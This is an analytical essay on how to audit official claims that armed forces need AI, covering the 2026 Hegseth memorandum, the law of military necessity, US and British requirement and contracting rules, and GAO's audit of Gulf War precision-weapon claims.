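# Claims that militaries need AI, and how to audit them

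## What a claim of military necessity asserts

Governments and armed forces often say they must buy artificial intelligence. They argue that combat has become too fast for people, that jamming cuts the radio link to drones, that the enemy has greater numbers, that a rival power will have the technology first, or that the forces cannot find enough staff. A necessity claim is a public or official statement that a force must have a certain system, which is much stronger than saying the system would be useful. Outsiders can check much of such a claim against public documents, test results and the record of recent wars, but only once they know exactly what the speaker asserted.

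On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, sent senior Pentagon leaders a memorandum on AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The US Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since late 2025. "We must have the latest and greatest AI models deployed for our warfighters," Hegseth wrote, and he ordered officials to arrange for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect fit between what an AI system does and what people want it to do.

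The "must" in Hegseth's sentence could refer to legal need, meaning that the law of war permits the measure because it is necessary; operational need, meaning that some unit cannot do its job without the newest models; or strategic need, meaning that the United States will lose its position against its rivals if it waits. Each kind of need requires different evidence.

### Legal necessity

Military necessity is a technical term in the law of war, the treaties and customs that govern how armed forces fight. Soldiers and lawyers have sometimes used it carelessly. In *Military Necessity and Humanity in International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2010) thought that no principle of that law was more central or more misunderstood, because some people have used it to excuse terrible abuses and others to demand impractical limits.

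The classic definition comes from the Lieber Code of 1863, formally titled *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States in the Field*, which the jurist Francis Lieber drafted for the Union army in the American Civil War. Under Article 14, military necessity covers measures that are both "indispensable for securing the ends of the war" and "lawful according to the modern law and usages of war". Article 15 allows an army to kill armed enemies, destroy property, block roads and communications, and deceive the enemy without breaking a promise. Article 16 rules out cruelty, torture to extort confessions, poison and the wanton devastation of a district. But Article 5, on martial law, contains the line "To save the country is paramount to all other considerations", which someone reading it alone could take as a licence for nearly anything.

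Many German jurists and officers held something close to that view from the late nineteenth century until the end of the Second World War. Their maxim was *Kriegsräson geht vor Kriegsmanier*, "necessity in war overrules the manner of warfare". *Military necessity* (Hayashi 2017) explains that, under this doctrine, a rule with no exception for necessity merely showed that its drafters thought it generally consistent with military need. When the two conflicted, the rule gave way. Elihu Root, a former US secretary of war, objected in a 1921 speech that the belligerent is the sole judge of its own necessity, so such a law binds nobody. The speech appears in *Read-Ahead Packet Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), a set of extracts from the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual.

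US judges at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine when they tried Wilhelm List and other German generals for killings and destruction in occupied Europe. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints their reasoning. List had too few troops to control Yugoslavia and Greece, but the high command refused to send more and demanded harsher treatment of the population. The judges said that a commander in that position could limit his operations or withdraw, but had to follow the rules even if that meant losing the war.

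Lothar Rendulic, another defendant, fared better on one charge. His army retreated into northern Norway in late 1944 and destroyed all the housing, transport and communications in the province of Finnmark, because he expected a Soviet pursuit. The pursuit never came on the scale he feared, but the judges acquitted him of this destruction because he could honestly have concluded at the time that necessity required it. They added that they did not have to decide whether the necessity had actually existed. That rule is sensible for judging a general's guilt but no use for judging a purchase, because an auditor has to ask whether the need actually exists.

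The US Department of Defense now defines military necessity as the principle that justifies whatever is needed to defeat the enemy "as quickly and efficiently as possible", unless the law of war prohibits it. This looks looser than Lieber's "indispensable", since an efficient measure need not be the only one that would work. But the department's lawyers also deny that necessity can override a rule. They argue that the rules already allow for the demands of war, because states wrote them with those demands in mind. Where a rule contains an exception for imperative necessity, the lawyers warn against confusing necessity with "mere convenience".

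The legal doctrine of military necessity has little to do with buying equipment. Leiden University's summary of Hayashi's thesis, *Military Necessity* (2017), lists four conditions that conduct must meet before necessity exempts it from a rule. The conduct must primarily serve a specific military purpose, that purpose must require it, the purpose must itself be lawful, and the conduct must otherwise comply with the law. All four concern what a belligerent does in a war, not what software it contracts for. Necessity can permit an act, but it doesn't oblige a state to own a particular machine. Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College who opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, concluded in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that military necessity has "little or no independent valence" when one assesses the legality of such weapons.

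### Operational and strategic need

An operational need exists when a force has a task that it cannot perform adequately with the people, equipment and methods it has. Suppose a warship has to survive an attack by anti-ship missiles, and nothing on board can stop them. The ship has an operational need. What it needs is a way to stop the missiles or make them miss, and a faster gun, a better decoy and an escort ship are all candidates. Sean Courtney, a US Navy officer, makes a related point about method: Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, praises a US Air Force guidebook that has teams work out what causes a capability gap before they look for a solution. (Defence ministries also have formal criteria for the urgent kind of need.)

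A state has a strategic need for a measure if, without it, the state would lose a position relative to its rivals that it has good reason to keep, such as the ability to deter an attack on an ally. This need can exist even if no unit is failing today. The relevant evidence is about what rivals are building and whether the technology would shift the balance between them and the state, and much of it concerns the future. Hegseth mostly claims this kind of need in his memorandum, where he writes of a race and of changes to the character of warfare over the next decade.

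Either need can exist without the other. An army may have a shortage of mechanics that no rival could exploit, and a state may be losing a technological lead while all its units perform their tasks well.

### How one sense turns into another

The most common error in claims of military necessity is to present convenience as necessity. Dwight Eisenhower, then the Allied commander in the Mediterranean, described this error in a December 1943 letter to his commanders about historic monuments in the path of the armies. American forces had spent the previous weeks fighting to break the German defences in Italy known as the Bernhardt Line (Bradsher and Naylor, 2014, *General Dwight D. Eisenhower and the Protection of Cultural Property*). Eisenhower accepted that nothing could stand against the argument of military necessity, but he wrote that people sometimes used the phrase when "military convenience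 or even personal convenience" would have been more honest. He did not want it to "cloak slackness or indifference". Hansard (1944), the record of the British Parliament, prints the letter.

Suppose an officer wants to shell a church tower because the unit would lose a night's sleep going round it. "We need to shell it" is true in the everyday sense, as when people say they need a coffee. But by calling it a military necessity, the officer justifies the same wish with the one argument that Eisenhower said nothing could stand against. Root criticized the same use of the term in Germany's 1914 invasion of Belgium, where he said the supposed necessity was only that Belgium offered the most advantageous route for attacking France.

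With AI, the borrowing is usually less deliberate. Courtney writes that the US reorganisation of 2025 raised AI "from a modernization priority to a wartime necessity". Hegseth told officials to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and his list of obstacles to remove included rules on hiring, contracting, and test and evaluation. A hiring rule that delays a software team may be a nuisance, but to show that lifting it is a necessity, someone would have to name a military task that fails while the rule stands. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports the view of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that the moment demands rapid adoption across the whole workforce to support both efficiency and fighting.

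People who claim military necessity also sometimes mistake a strategic need for an operational one. Even if the United States must stay ahead of its rivals in military AI, it does not follow that each of the three million people whom Hegseth wants to equip with AI models needs the newest one for their own work.

### The argument in five premises

A necessity claim becomes testable when someone writes it out as an argument about a specific force, task, system and date. The argument has five premises.

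1. Threat: by the date, the force will face the danger that the claim describes.
2. Gap: with its present means, the force cannot perform the task adequately against that danger.
3. Performance: with the system, the force could perform the task adequately in the conditions that it will really meet.
4. Alternatives: nothing cheaper or safer that the force could have by then would suffice.
5. Timing: if the system arrives after the date, it arrives too late to prevent the failure.

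Conclusion: the force must have the system by the date.

The argument rests on the assumption that the force should have the task, even given what it takes to carry it out. Whoever assigned the task can reconsider it. The judges in List's case recognized this option when they told a commander short of troops to attempt less.

If any one of the five premises is false, the conclusion no longer follows, even if the other four are true. For example, a threat may be grave but the proposed remedy useless. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, and independent of the rest, should give all five together about a one-in-three chance (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). In practice the premises are not independent, because a graver threat also makes a gap more likely, so the real figure is probably somewhat higher.

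Hegseth's sentence about the newest models leaves out most of this. On the threat, he mentions "AI-enabled adversaries" without describing what they can do. On the gap, he writes that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", but he names no task at which an older model fails. As evidence of performance, he says that models are improving every day, which is true in general but doesn't show how well they do any military job. He does not discuss alternatives, although an older model that the forces have tested thoroughly seems an obvious one. He specifies 30 days but does not explain why 60 would be too late. A directive is not meant as a proof, and this one has a classified annex, so evidence may exist that the public cannot see, but nobody could confirm the claim from the public text alone.

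### Useful, sufficient and inevitable

Officials and their critics often argue for something near necessity and then write "necessary" in the conclusion.

The claim closest to "necessary" is "useful". Schmitt and Thurnher argue that autonomous weapons are valuable, and therefore not superfluous, because unlike manned systems they can attack without putting an operator at risk. This is a sound argument that the weapons are useful. But a remotely piloted drone also keeps its operator out of danger, so this advantage alone cannot show that a force needs the autonomous version. An argument for necessity would have to rest on something the remotely piloted drone cannot do.

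A thing is sufficient for a task if having it is enough to get the task done. A contract under which companies deliver new models promptly may well be necessary for meeting Hegseth's 30-day rule, but it is not sufficient, because approval to run new software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services that Courtney examined. Conversely, showing that a system does the job does not show that the force needs it, because something else might do the job too.

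This distinction also explains why the premises include performance. The premises on gap and alternatives are enough to establish that a system is strictly necessary for a task, meaning that the task cannot succeed without it. But they do not establish that the system works, and a ministry gains nothing by buying one that doesn't.

Calling something inevitable is a forecast that it will happen, which is different from claiming that it is needed. An army can need ammunition and still run out. Schmitt and Thurnher expected in 2013 that operational realities would drive the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal targeting decisions, and wrote that a force without fully autonomous weapons would "inevitably" cede the initiative to a faster enemy. Their expectation about US policy could come true for bad reasons, if every state bought such weapons out of fear that the others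 would. Their warning about the slower force is a necessity claim, but the word "inevitably" is not evidence for it.

### A hard case

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Nathan Wood uses an imagined weapon to show that a capability can be useful without being necessary. The weapon scans a battlefield in a fraction of a second, tells armed people from unarmed ones, and shoots better than any human. It can also move closer to make sure of a target, because losing a robot matters far less than losing a soldier. Wood grants supporters of such weapons all of these abilities, but argues that a machine this capable has little need to kill, and that killing without need would be wrong. He would therefore make such weapons autonomous but nonlethal.

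If Wood is right, the lethal robot is plainly useful but unnecessary. There are two decent replies, one of them legal. The US Department of Defense holds that the law of war does not require a force to capture enemy fighters it could attack, and that the force may judge necessity by the needs of the whole war as well as those of the moment. Nils Melzer, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, took the narrower view in 2009 that an army may do only what is actually necessary in the circumstances. On the American reading, a killing can be lawful, and meet the legal test of necessity, even though the force had another way to complete its task.

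The other reply is factual. Wood assumes the robot's abilities for the sake of argument, but a real machine might be good at hitting people and poor at stopping them by gentler means. Non-lethal force also seems unlikely to stop a tank. So the answer varies with the task and the available alternatives, and the argument depends mainly on its premise about those alternatives.

### Three kinds of military AI

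An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition follows a 2023 US directive, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes as the most commonly cited source, though no definition is universally accepted. The Phalanx gun on warships is an old and simple example. Its crew sets limits such as speed and altitude, and the gun then detects and fires at incoming missiles within those limits.

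A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or options to a person who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes two Israeli examples. Lavender ranks people by how likely they are to pose a threat, using data such as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Israel says a human operator must approve every strike.

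A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, such as the large language models behind commercial chatbots. The same model may draft letters and summarise intelligence reports, because its makers do not build it for one military task. The categories can overlap, since engineers can put a language model inside a decision-support system, so it is usually safer to sort a system by what it does than by the technology inside it.

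Evidence about one kind of system is of little use in judging another, mainly because success means something different for each. Phalanx succeeds if its gun hits the missile. A decision-support system succeeds if officers decide better with it than without it, so a test has to include the officers, who may trust the machine too readily. A frontier model faces an open-ended range of requests that no single test covers, and under a 30-day rule its successor may arrive before testers have finished. US forces have for many years run Aegis and Patriot, two missile defence systems that can engage targets under human supervision. That record supports using machines to shoot down missiles, but it is not evidence that a machine can distinguish combatants from civilians or that a chatbot can plan a campaign.

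The data behind each system matters too. Wood and colleagues discuss a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker trained its targeting software on more than 800,000 images. That would make less than ten hours of film at 24 frames per second, and they doubt it is enough for a weapon. Their doubt concerns pictures of targets, and other systems raise different worries, even within decision support. A facial recognition system may misidentify people from some ethnic groups, while software that transcribes intercepted radio calls may misread a harmless local expression.

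Closely related systems are a partial exception. Courtney considers software that the US Air Force has certified for predicting faults in aircraft engines, and that the Navy might adapt for ships' turbines. Navy testers would not even have to look at the Air Force's results, which Courtney regards as a defect. This criticism seems fair because the two jobs are alike, although the turbines would still need some testing of their own. Courtney also notes that a model trained on the Navy's sonar data would be useless to the Army without new data.

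Hegseth's memorandum uses one word for the whole range. Its seven lead projects include Swarm Forge, a contest for finding new ways to fight with AI; Agent Network, which is to support decisions from campaign planning to the strike; and GenAI.mil, which is to give commercial models to the entire workforce. The claim of necessity for each project needs its own five premises. For example, a successful trial in Swarm Forge would not show whether a payroll clerk needs the latest model.

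## What requirement and doctrine documents can show

Before an armed force can buy a major piece of equipment, somebody normally has to write down why the force needs it. The US Department of Defense calls this document a requirement, which is a formal statement, approved inside the department, of a capability that a force is to obtain. When an official says that the forces must have an AI system, an auditor can look for the requirement behind the statement and see which of the five premises its writers tried to establish.

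### How a need became official until 2025

For about two decades the largest requirements went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). A military service compared its tasks with what its forces could do, and wrote up any shortfall as a capability gap. It also had to explain why new tactics, training or organisation, which officials call non-materiel changes, would not close the gap without new equipment. A later document set out what the equipment had to do, such as how far a missile had to fly. The documents then went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which consists of the services' vice chiefs and is led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The council reviewed the documents and validated them, meaning it accepted the need as real.

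An auditor with access to such a file would find arguments about the threat and the gap, and at least the start of an argument about alternatives. The file usually contained only a forecast of performance, because the equipment did not exist yet.

Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, abolished JCIDS on 20 August 2025 in an order titled *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Office of the Secretary of War, 2025). Most of the former officials and experts Breaking Defense reached for *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* welcomed the change.

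The most common complaint was that the system was slow. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, a requirement could spend more than 800 days in it, or two budget cycles. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, checked a selection of documents and found that none had met the Joint Staff's own guideline of 103 days. The Joint Staff had no evidence behind that figure and had never measured how long reviews took. Some of the officials who sponsored the documents told GAO that they cared more about quality than speed. That is a fair point, but without measurements nobody could tell how much of the delay improved quality.

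Critics also complained that the requirements paperwork had little to do with funding. In February 2025 the defence analysts Patt and Greenwalt, in *Required to Fail*, called JCIDS "a burdensome layer of ceremony, divorced from the real decisions". A service could get a requirement approved and never receive the funds to meet it. In June 2026 GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* criticised the reverse problem, a budget process in which programmes have to secure long-term funding before the department knows what the military needs. So neither a validated requirement nor a budget line is reliable evidence of the other.

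The most important complaint for an auditor came from Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, who told Breaking Defense that the council "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". This is a quip rather than a count, but suppose it is roughly right, and the council approved 95 per cent of the requests that reflected a real need and 90 per cent of those that didn't (the figures are invented). Someone who initially thought a request equally likely to be sound or unsound should raise the chance that it was sound from 50 per cent to about 51 after learning that the council had approved it. Approval that nearly every request receives is almost worthless as evidence, so people who quoted JCIDS approval as proof of need had very little support for their claim.

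Eric Felt, who used to work on space acquisition for the Air Force, made a different argument. He said that the most successful recent programmes had all been exempt from JCIDS, and that this "should tell us something" about its value. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because leaders tend to exempt the programmes they most want and are most willing to pay for, and those programmes might have done well under any system.

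### Ranked problems and services that judge themselves

Under an order from Hegseth and Feinberg, the council now ranks Key Operational Problems and their capability gaps each year, drawing on the national defence strategy and the department's ideas about future war. Each problem describes a need without specifying a solution. A hypothetical example is "keep airfields working under missile attack", which leaves open whether the answer is an AI-guided interceptor, more concrete, or a larger number of smaller airfields.

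A new board then picks problems from the top of the list and recommends funding solutions from a reserve that the department planned to set aside starting with the 2027 budget cycle. Engineers under the department's research and acquisition chiefs are to analyse the problems, present them to companies and run experiments. The order also requires them to support non-materiel parts of a solution as well as new equipment.

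This is in some ways an improvement for checking claims of necessity. A high rank is evidence that senior officers take a danger seriously and think present means fall short, which is relevant to the threat and the gap but doesn't support any particular product. If a company or an official says the Joint Chiefs have made autonomous drones a top need, an auditor can ask which problem the Joint Chiefs ranked and who showed that drones were the way to solve it. The experiments could help answer the second question, provided they compare drones with something else. But outsiders may see little of this. Under the order, industry will get only "a suitable version" of each problem, and the public will presumably get no more.

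The other half of the reform makes auditing harder, because the council stopped validating the services' own requirements except where the law obliges it to. A document now counts as a joint requirement only if the vice chairman signs a memorandum that cites the legal basis and gives a "suitable justification of necessity". The Joint Staff then has 15 days to decide, with a single round of comments. Everything else goes back to the service that wants the system, which then decides for itself whether the need is real.

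A senior service official told Breaking Defense anonymously that without the council, there was one less gate to pass, but that it had been "an important one for rigor" because it let the rest of the forces see what each service was building. The official cited the Army's rush to buy drones. If the Army is buying small drones for use in the Pacific, they will not suit commanders who have to operate across vast distances there. The threat and the capability gap could both be real and the drones could still fail on performance, which officers from outside the Army would be more likely to notice.

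If Kendall is right, the auditor has lost few refusals to examine. But even a council that refuses nobody can make a service write down its reasons in a standard form and let rivals for the same money read them. The services now set their own forms. In July 2026, nearly a year after the order, the U.S. Air Force's *Interim Air Force Guidance for Requirements Process* (2026) was a temporary set of rules.

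GAO examined the services' plans in *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, a report of 3 December 2026 that shares its main title with the June report. According to the report, the department takes an average of 12 years to deliver a new weapon system. GAO said the traditional policies contributed to billions of dollars of spending on equipment that did not consistently meet the forces' needs or arrive when they needed it. One weakness was that the services had trouble incorporating users' feedback. An old requirement could therefore misjudge what a service's own people needed, even if the service followed the procedure when writing it.

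GAO then compared each service's planned reforms with the practices of companies that develop products quickly. The plans included some of these practices, such as giving interested parties a say in the decisions of portfolio managers, who oversee groups of related programmes. But they fell short on developing products in repeated small steps and on letting the managers make trade-offs, such as accepting less range for an earlier delivery. GAO attributed this partly to the services' hesitancy about handing over so much power, and partly to the difficulty of joining up requirements, budgets and purchasing, which had long been separate.

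GAO made 24 recommendations in the report, all still open when it listed them. Several of those to the Air Force would also help an auditor. GAO wants portfolio managers to review their requirements every year, derive broad areas of need from regular assessments of users and technology, and judge early, basic versions of a product by how much they contribute to the portfolio's goals. If the Air Force does this, there should be a dated record of what users lacked and how much a first version helped them.

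A requirement that managers revise every year is harder to audit, though, because someone checking a claim from January against a document from June may be comparing it with a different need. GAO examined whether the reforms would deliver weapons faster and closer to what users want, but it did not review individual requirements to see whether cheaper means would have met them.

### Urgent requests from commanders

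Ordinary requirements cover needs years ahead, so a commander whose people are under attack this month needs a separate process. Hegseth and Feinberg ordered the Joint Staff to keep receiving requests from the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or of a certain kind, and to simplify the existing procedures for urgent requests.

The Joint Staff's manual of 5 August 2026 sets five criteria for such a request, which it calls a Joint Immediate Combatant Command Requirement. One is that non-materiel changes cannot solve the problem. The manual also states, "This is not about making a mission more efficient," which would settle many arguments about military AI.

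The two rules address errors common in the claims examined so far. The rule on non-materiel changes covers part of the premise on alternatives and puts the burden on the requesting commander. The manual's rule on efficiency excludes convenience as a reason for a commander to demand something ahead of other requests. It is stricter than the department's legal definition of military necessity, which governs what a force may do to an enemy and counts efficiency in a measure's favour.

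Suppose an air base is attacked by groups of 20 explosive drones. Its guns and jammers stop about 12 of each group, and the rest have killed people and destroyed aircraft. The base commander has already moved aircraft apart, built shelters, retrained the gun crews and borrowed two guns from another command, but drones still get through. The command asks for a system that can track and shoot at many drones at once, and wants it within four months. This request does well on both rules because the mission is failing, the commander has tried the obvious changes that need no new equipment, and nobody could describe the purpose as saving effort.

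Even so, it supports only the claim that the base needs some way to stop the remaining eight drones. An autonomous gun might do that, but so might more guns of the present kind. The commander would also have to show that the new system works against drones like these, in the weather and clutter around that base.

A planning staff might want a frontier model to draft its daily briefing. Four officers now spend three hours on the briefing, and they expect to spend one with the model. The commander already gets it on time and has no complaints about it. This request fails because the staff already does the task adequately. The model would only save time, which a shorter briefing would also do. It may still be worth buying through the ordinary channels.

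The three hours would be a cause of failure rather than an inconvenience if the enemy moved so fast that the briefing was always out of date when it arrived, and commanders were losing units because of it. The staff would still have to show that cutting the briefing to one page didn't fix the problem. When officials say that AI will make a task faster, an auditor should ask what goes wrong at the present speed.

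### Urgency in contracts

Once a force has a requirement, it has to find a supplier, normally through open competition under US law. One of the seven exceptions is for "unusual and compelling urgency". An agency can use it when it needs something so urgently that the government would suffer serious injury unless the agency could limit the number of companies it approaches.

Anyone searching for these cases needs two sets of section numbers, because the government has rewritten the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its rulebook for buying. The urgency exception is at 6.103-2 in the *FAR Overhaul* text and appears as 6.302-2 in older contracts. The written justification is at 6.104 in the new text and appears as 6.303 in older contracts. Schwabe's *Redline 48 CFR FAR Part 6* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, is a convenient way to match them.

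The justification is one of the better documents for an auditor because a named official has to sign it. By statute it must describe what the agency needs, show why the exception applies, include a finding that the expected price is fair, and either describe a market survey or explain why none was done. The law also forbids an agency to skip competition because it failed to plan ahead or feared losing its funds. If a command knew for two years that its software licence would run out and then declared an emergency in the final month, the agency could not lawfully rely on that deadline, even though it was real.

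Justifications for larger contracts need approval from more senior officials. Thompson Hine's *FAR 2.0 Key Takeaways from FAR Parts 6 and 11 Overhaul* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, a contracting officer could approve a justification alone for contracts up to $750,000. Above that, approval passed to an official whose job is to promote competition. At $15 million it passed to the head of the buying organisation and, for the Department of Defense, at $100 million to its senior procurement executive. The paper also notes that the rewrite kept all seven exceptions but reduced what a justification must contain, so newer justifications may give an auditor less information.

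Officials may write an urgency justification after they award the contract. That is reasonable when people are in danger, but the document may then be a defence of a decision already made. The time limit is a better check. A contract awarded for urgency may run for no more than a year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances. DoD, GSA and NASA's 2015 rule, *Clarification on Justification for Urgent Noncompetitive Awards Exceeding One Year*, makes clear that this finding is needed whether the contract exceeds a year from the start or is later extended past a year. An "urgent" AI contract in its third year should therefore have a finding on file, which an auditor can ask to see.

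A sound justification is good evidence on timing. It is much weaker evidence for the other premises, because in it the agency explains why it could not wait for more bidders but assumes that it should make the purchase. The absence of a justification proves little, because agencies can also buy prototypes through agreements known as other transactions, which fall outside the regulation. The department has used these agreements for a good deal of its work with AI companies.

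### What doctrine proves

Doctrine is a force's official guidance on how it fights, and people often quote it to show that a force needs some technology. In the United States, the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual for writing joint doctrine applies to the services, the combatant commands and other participating bodies. A sentence that gets through this process is good evidence of what the forces as a whole have agreed to do.

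Doctrine is good evidence of intended use. If it requires an officer to approve each target that software proposes, the force intends to use the software for decision support, whatever the manufacturer claims. An auditor can also compare doctrine with a service's claims. If a service says people are too slow to approve targets, but its own manuals require them to approve every one, either the manuals are out of date or the service does not fully believe its claim.

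Doctrine cannot show that a military needs AI. US joint doctrine is supposed to be based on existing forces and equipment, and writers put their ideas about future equipment into separate papers called concepts. Concepts are proposals, and their writers may assume that a technology works in order to explore what a force could do with it. A concept in which swarms of drones defeat an invasion fleet does not prove that the swarms would win or that the navy needs them. Chinese military writing about "intelligentised" war calls for the same caution, because it is evidence of what Chinese officers hope to do.

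Other documents set rules about safety and control. The best known is US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires thorough testing under realistic conditions. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials must review the plan before development starts and again before the forces receive the weapon. Contrary to a common belief, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

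The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including human-supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attack. The drone defences in the invented request above might well be exempt. Reviewers look at whether people can control the weapon, how its makers have limited the risk of failure, how they will test it and whether it is lawful. They do not have to ask whether a remotely piloted weapon would do the same job. Approval therefore means that a weapon has met a standard for safety and control, but it does not establish that the military needs the weapon.

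The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review, though not the legal review, "in cases of urgent military need". A claim of need can therefore remove a check on the weapon. This makes a weak claim more dangerous than usual, because the officials who skip the review are the people who would have examined whether the weapon performs. An auditor who learns of a waiver should ask for evidence of the urgency, and ask whether the review would have taken longer than the threat allowed.

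### The British documents

Britain published a Strategic Defence Review in June 2025. Three outsiders led it: George Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO; Richard Barrons, a retired general; and Fiona Hill, a former White House adviser on Russia. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations. The review called for the forces to move quickly towards AI and autonomy, and to build a "digital targeting web" by 2027, a network connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons. For the army, it proposed a mix of 20 per cent crewed vehicles, 40 per cent reusable uncrewed vehicles, and 40 per cent shells, missiles and one-way drones.

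This is closer to a claim of strategic need than anything in US joint doctrine. It is also specific enough that an auditor can check in 2027 whether the web exists. The proportions are harder to assess. To show that the army needs this mix, someone would have to compare it with others, such as one with twice as many crewed vehicles, against the same enemy and at the same cost.

Britain's rules for using AI are in a separate document, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, issued by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024. It requires teams to assess a system's ethical risks throughout its life, make named people responsible for those risks, and refer the more serious ones to more senior officials. Since 2022, British policy has also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the American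 phrase about human judgment, the people who apply this requirement must decide much of what it means.

The demands of the two British documents can conflict. A team that has to help deliver the targeting web by 2027 also has to show that the AI inside it is dependable, and the review's deadline is no reason to expect that work to go faster. If the team falls behind, its managers may be tempted to cut the checks short and claim that this was necessary. They would then have to explain what the forces could not do in 2028 without the web, and citing the review's deadline would not be enough.

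## What tests, exercises and combat records can show

A requirement usually contains only a forecast of how a system will perform. Once the system exists, people can try it, and officials who say they need it often point to the results, such as a film of a drone finding its target, a war game that the better-equipped side won, or figures from a real war. Most of this evidence concerns performance. Some of it is also relevant to the threat, the gap or the alternatives, but it is little help in judging timing, which depends largely on what the enemy will have and when.

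### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

A vendor demonstration is the weakest kind of evidence. The company chooses the target, the weather and the day, and shows that its system can work at least once. That supports a small part of the premise about performance and none of the other premises. The usual problem is that the company shows only its successes. If a drone hits its target in three flights out of ten and the company shows film of only those three, the buyer will badly overrate the drone even though the film is genuine. An auditor should therefore ask how many attempts there were.

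An experiment tests an idea, often one about equipment that the force does not have yet. The US Air Force's trials of AI planning software are an example. A good experiment gives the same task to people with the new tool and people without it, so it can support the premises on gap and alternatives as well as performance. Without a comparison group, it may show that a staff finished its plan in an hour with the tool, but not whether the staff would have taken just as long without it. Experiments can also mislead when the organisers enter data by hand. Software looks very good at choosing targets if the organisers type in the enemy's correct positions, which somebody would have to find in a war.

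In an exercise, forces rehearse with the people, equipment and doctrine they would take to war, so exercises can show where those means fall short. If a brigade loses contact with its drones every time the opposing side jams the radio link, its present means are probably inadequate. But units come to an exercise to practise particular things, and they cannot practise a landing if the opponent sinks the ships on the way. Organisers therefore script the opponent, which is sensible for training but means that a win in the exercise is not evidence that the force would have won a real battle.

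In an operational test, typical users work in realistic combat conditions with a system like the one troops will receive, and independent evaluators judge the outcome. This is the best evidence on performance that can be planned in advance. But testers usually don't question the assumed threat, and a system can pass without anyone having tried a cheaper one.

Combat records rank highest because they involve a real enemy trying to win, so they can support the premises on threat and gap in a way that no test can. But nobody controls the conditions, armies prefer to publish their successes, and the baseline for comparison, such as how often the older weapon missed, may be classified. All of these problems apply to combat data from Ukraine and Iran. The ranking is therefore rough, since a buyer learns more about one weapon from a careful operational test than from a badly kept combat record.

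### The Gulf War audit

In early 1991 the United States and its allies bombed Iraqi forces for 43 days and drove them out of Kuwait. The Pentagon and the manufacturers made striking claims about the precision weapons used, and the Pentagon cited their success when it planned what to buy next. Members of Congress asked GAO to check the claims. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) is the public version of a classified report it issued the year before.

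The auditors combined a history of strikes compiled by Air Force researchers with damage reports the Defense Intelligence Agency had written during the war. The history covered 862 numbered targets and listed the aircraft and bombs used on each. The auditors counted an attack as fully successful if, according to the last damage report, it had met its objective and no further strike was necessary. They also interviewed 108 pilots. The agency had assessed only 357 of the 862 targets, and the auditors left out the A-10, a cheap and heavily used attack aircraft, because at least a third of its strike data were unclear.

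The best-known claim was the department's statement to Congress that 80 per cent of the bombs dropped by the F-117, a stealth aircraft that radar has trouble detecting, hit their targets. GAO checked the database of the wing that flew the aircraft and found that 535 of 1,677 reported hits, about a third, either lacked supporting video or conflicted with other data. The wing's own analysts had entered remarks such as "Hit on wrong bunker" beside some of these hits. In peacetime training, the wing counted a bomb that landed more than three feet from its aimpoint as a gross error and a drop without video as a miss. During the war, it counted a bomb that had probably hurt the enemy as a hit.

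Leaving out all the doubtful hits lowers the rate to about 55 per cent, so the true figure was between 55 and 80 per cent. The auditors also found that pilots dropped bombs on only 75 per cent of planned strikes; bad weather prevented most of the others. The chance that a planned strike would hit its target was therefore between 41 per cent (0.75 × 0.55) and 60 per cent (0.75 × 0.80).

The department replied that this "corrects exaggerated information", but that even two bombs in five on target represented a quantum leap in accuracy. Both points are fair. The figure fell from 80 per cent partly because the evidence for the hits was weak, and partly because the measure changed from the share of bombs dropped that hit to the share of planned strikes that hit. A commander deciding how many aircraft to send needs the second figure. A success rate for an AI-guided drone can mislead in the same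 way if it leaves out the drones that never took off.

Texas Instruments advertised its guidance kit for laser-guided bombs with the phrase "one target, one bomb". The auditors examined 20 targets with one aimpoint each and found that aircrews had dropped at least two of these bombs on each target, four on average and ten at most. This refutes the slogan as a description of the war but does not prove that one bomb could never have been enough. Many of the targets were hardened bunkers, which typically need more than one. In other cases nobody knew that the target was already destroyed. At Tallil airfield at least seven bombs hit one bunker, although aircraft video showed that the third and fourth had done the required damage.

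The department reported a 98 per cent success rate for the Tomahawk cruise missile, which counted only the launch. GAO called the figure misleading and gave the share of missiles that hit their aimpoints, but censors deleted that number from the public version. Because this baseline is classified, a reader can learn that the claim was wrong but not by how much.

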